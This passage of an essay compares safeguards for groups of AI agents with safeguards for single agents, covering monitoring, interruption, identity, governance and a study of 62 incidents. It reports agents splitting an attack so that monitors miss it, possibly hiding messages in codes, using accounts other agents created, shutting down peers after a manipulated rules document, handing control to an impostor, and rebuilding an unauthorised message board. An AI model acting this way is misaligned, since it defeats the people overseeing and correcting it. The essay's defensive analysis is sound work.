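Even a reviewer with enough time can miss a danger that arises from a combination of requests. She might reasonably approve one agent's request to move customer records into temporary storage and, an hour later, another agent's request to empty that storage. She needs to see requests grouped by the resource they affect, which is rarely necessary when one agent works through one plan. An AI reviewer could read more requests, but it might miss the same dangers as the agents if they share a model.

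### Monitoring

Action logs are as useful for a hundred agents as for one, but a developer can read every agent's log and still miss what the group is doing. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude agents in an espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the company's monitoring failed because the hackers had divided the work among agents so that each part looked harmless. As far as he knows, all current monitoring methods track each agent separately.

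Shared files can cause a similar problem without any attacker. Reid and colleagues describe four agents in the AI Village organising an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Creating an empty file would not look alarming in one agent's log. A record of who created each shared file, and from what source, might have revealed the mistake.

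Telukunta and colleagues propose measuring *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *k* is below 1 and stays constant, one initial failure leads on average to

1/(1 − *k*)

failures in total, including itself. That is two failures when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the expected number grows until agents run out or somebody intervenes. A monitor that counts errors agent by agent cannot distinguish ten unrelated errors from one error that spread to nine other agents. Only the second case calls for cutting the connections between agents.

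Agents may also learn to hide misconduct from a monitor if developers reward them for passing its checks. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping monitoring results out of training. The same advice applies to a single agent, but agents in a group could also hide their messages by developing a code that people can't read.

### Interruption

A developer can stop a single agent and then inspect its work. If the developer stops an orchestrator in a group, the subagents it started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an orchestrator also shut down its subagents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal doesn't reach it. Casper and Mindermann list kill switches that agents cannot tamper with for a single task, a session and the whole system.

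Stopping only some of the agents in a group can be worse than stopping none. Suppose one agent copies customer records into a new database while another deletes the old copies. If the developer pauses only the first, the second may delete records that nobody has copied yet. She needs a way to pause both, or a rule that the second agent deletes only records it has found in the new database. Saved checkpoints would help too, as they do with a single agent.

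Stopping the agents may also require dealing with the messages, memories and scheduled tasks they leave behind, which can restart the same behaviour in new agents. OpenAI removed a message board but not the behaviour that had produced it, and the board came back. For a single agent, clearing its memory and restarting it might be enough.

A stop button that makes one supervised agent safer could become dangerous if every agent can use one on its peers. In Shapira's study, a user persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules in a shared document, then changed the document. The agent followed the new rules and tried to shut down other agents. In Anthropic's experiment with the Python program, agents killed one another's work without being tricked into it. It would be safer to let any agent pause its own work and ask for a general stop, but leave the decision to stop the others to someone with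 authority over them.

### Traceable identity

With one agent, it is usually obvious which agent acted and for whom. With many copies of a model, the model's name doesn't identify which copy deleted a record. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for each running agent, linked to a named person accountable for it. Casper and Mindermann point out that orchestrators now create short-lived agents, which makes permanent login credentials impractical. The identifier has to stay in the log, even though the credentials can expire with the agent.

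Agents can also undermine identification by sharing accounts, because the account behind an action then no longer shows which agent took it. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that instances of the model Mythos 5 had used GitHub accounts that other agents created.

Agents also need to identify people. In Shapira's study, one agent accepted an impostor as its owner and handed over administrative control. Two others rejected a different impostor, but their check was circular, so they were right partly by luck. The study concludes that the agents let people establish authority in conversation by being confident or persistent enough. This weakens the other safeguards too, because waiting for approval is safe only if the agent can tell who is entitled to give it.

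Tracing an action doesn't always locate a fault. In the codebase from the opening example, a complete log would show which agent made each of the conflicting edits, but neither edit was wrong by itself. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and suggest deciding in advance who is accountable for the system's results. The developer could take responsibility for all three agents without knowing which one to blame.

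### Who can apply the safeguards

In a framework written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort groups of agents by the minimum governance they share.

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can apply the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Three coding agents at one firm | The firm, to every agent |
| Several organisations under shared rules | A buyer's and a seller's agents in a marketplace | Each firm to its own agents, and the marketplace to what passes between them |
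| Nobody in common | A firm's agent meets a stranger's agent on the open internet | Each party to its own agents, with help from any public standards both follow |

OpenAI had the easiest of these arrangements because it ran all the agents and could have restricted, monitored or stopped any of them without another organisation's permission. Hugging Face had no authority over the agents and could only defend its own systems. The incident shows that having authority over a group of agents is not enough if nobody uses it.

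When a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, the buyer's firm can limit its agent's spending and require a person to approve large orders. The firm can stop dealing with the seller's agent, but it can't shut that agent down or inspect the seller's logs. The marketplace could require both agents to have verified identities and suspend one that breaks the rules. If the buyer's agent places a wrong order, the firm may need the seller's agreement to cancel it, while a developer can often restore a file on her own.

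A firm can move from one arrangement to another without noticing. Suppose an insurer builds an agent to answer customers' questions, and a customer sends her own agent to ask them. The insurer still governs everything on its side, but it now also deals with an agent it doesn't control. Safeguards that assume a person at the other end, such as a limit based on how fast people type, may stop working.

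### What 62 incidents involved

Telukunta and colleagues reject the idea of a single control problem. They argue that governing agents is "four problems, not one" and assign each problem to a layer with its own science:

- *Single agents:* control theory.
- *Groups of agents:* the theory of complex adaptive systems, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from local interactions.
- *People supervising agents:* cybernetics.
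- *Large-scale deployment:* the engineering of reliable operations, including testing, rollback and cost limits.

The framework was tested on 62 public reports of AI agents failing. Thirty-five came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from disclosures by companies and researchers, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The sample excludes physical robots and experiments on hypothetical attacks. Forty-eight of the incidents date from 2025 or the first seven months of 2026.

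They report that 83% of the incidents involved mechanisms that single-agent controls alone do not cover. That figure appears to count only the 52 incidents they assigned mainly to the single-agent layer, 43 of which (83%) also involved operations. Their tables imply that at least 53 of all 62 incidents, or 85%, involved one of the other three layers, so the correction is small.

The 83% includes incidents with only one agent, so it isn't the share of multi-agent failures. For example, an incident counts towards the figure if a lone agent deletes a database that nobody has backed up. Interaction between agents played a part in only 27% of the incidents, compared with 79% for operations and 69% for human supervision.

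Telukunta and colleagues define an incident's main layer as the earliest one that would have stopped the failure if it had worked correctly, which also affects what the numbers mean. Suppose a malicious instruction misleads one agent, spreads to five others, and gets past a tired reviewer. Better defences in the first agent would have prevented the failure, so the main layer is the single agent, even though most of the damage came later.

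Under this rule, 84% of the incidents belong mainly to the single-agent layer. Only 15% belong mainly to groups or human supervision, where the researchers had expected a substantial share. A defender of the practical version could cite the 84% as evidence that good single-agent controls would prevent most failures, and a critic could cite the 83% as evidence that they are not enough. Both can be right because the two figures measure different things. The 84% also assumes a well-designed agent, which a developer may not have.

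The classification is uncertain. AI models did the first round of coding, and the lead researcher settled their disagreements. Two models from different companies agreed fairly well on the main layer, with a kappa of 0.643, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed much less on the additional layers. On average, both models assigned only about 17% of the additional layers that either one assigned to an incident. The 83% depends heavily on those additional layers, and so does the 27% for interaction between agents.

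Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported publicly, and few firms have run large groups of agents for long. The sample is therefore better evidence that failures often have several causes than of how much each cause contributes, and it might understate group failures.

### One framework or two

Casper and Mindermann list human oversight and multi-agent stability as separate entries among ten principles for managing agents. Multi-agent stability means resilience to failures that arise from interactions, such as errors that spread or agents that overload a shared resource. Human oversight concerns where people should review an agent's actions and how to keep that review meaningful. Reid and colleagues treat human oversight as one of the practices that come under strain when agents interact, and examine it within each type of governance.

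The two documents are more alike than their layouts suggest. Most of the other eight principles in the Singapore list, including least privilege, traceable identity and interruptibility, apply to one agent and to many. The Australian framework also adds safeguards whenever agents interact or cross organisational boundaries. Both documents support a common set of tools with additions for groups of agents, which is a weaker claim than the practical version. Neither tests whether a particular safeguard reduces harm, and Casper and Mindermann describe their findings on agents as exploratory.

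With one framework, a firm can build a single identity system and a single log, and use both for the developer's review and for tracing messages between agents. One framework can also close gaps between teams. If one team checks what each agent delivers and another manages the approved channels, neither is responsible for finding an unauthorised message board. A team responsible for the whole system has a reason to look for it.

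But a common framework can miss group effects if its designers only extend tools they built for single agents. Telukunta and colleagues examined the documentation of 22 tools for managing agents and found that three partly covered the group layer and none fully covered it. A firm could buy several of these tools, give every agent a log, a stop button and an identity, and still not see an error spread between agents. The review could have missed undocumented features, but it is some evidence that existing tools do not provide the additions groups need.

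A common framework can also blur responsibility. Casper and Mindermann divide many duties among the companies that build agents, the firms that deploy them and the cloud platforms that run them, and list others as shared. Some sharing is unavoidable, because no company can see every agent that uses a common service. But if each company assumes that another is watching for failures between agents, it's possible that none of them is. The framework should make someone responsible for this and give them access to the logs and authority to pause the agents.

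A firm could run two drills to check whether its common safeguards cover both problems. In one, it would plant a fault in a single agent's work. In the other, each agent's work would be correct by itself but the combination would be harmful, as with the two storage requests. If reviewers caught the first fault but missed the second, the firm could keep its shared tools but would have to add a check on the agents as a group.
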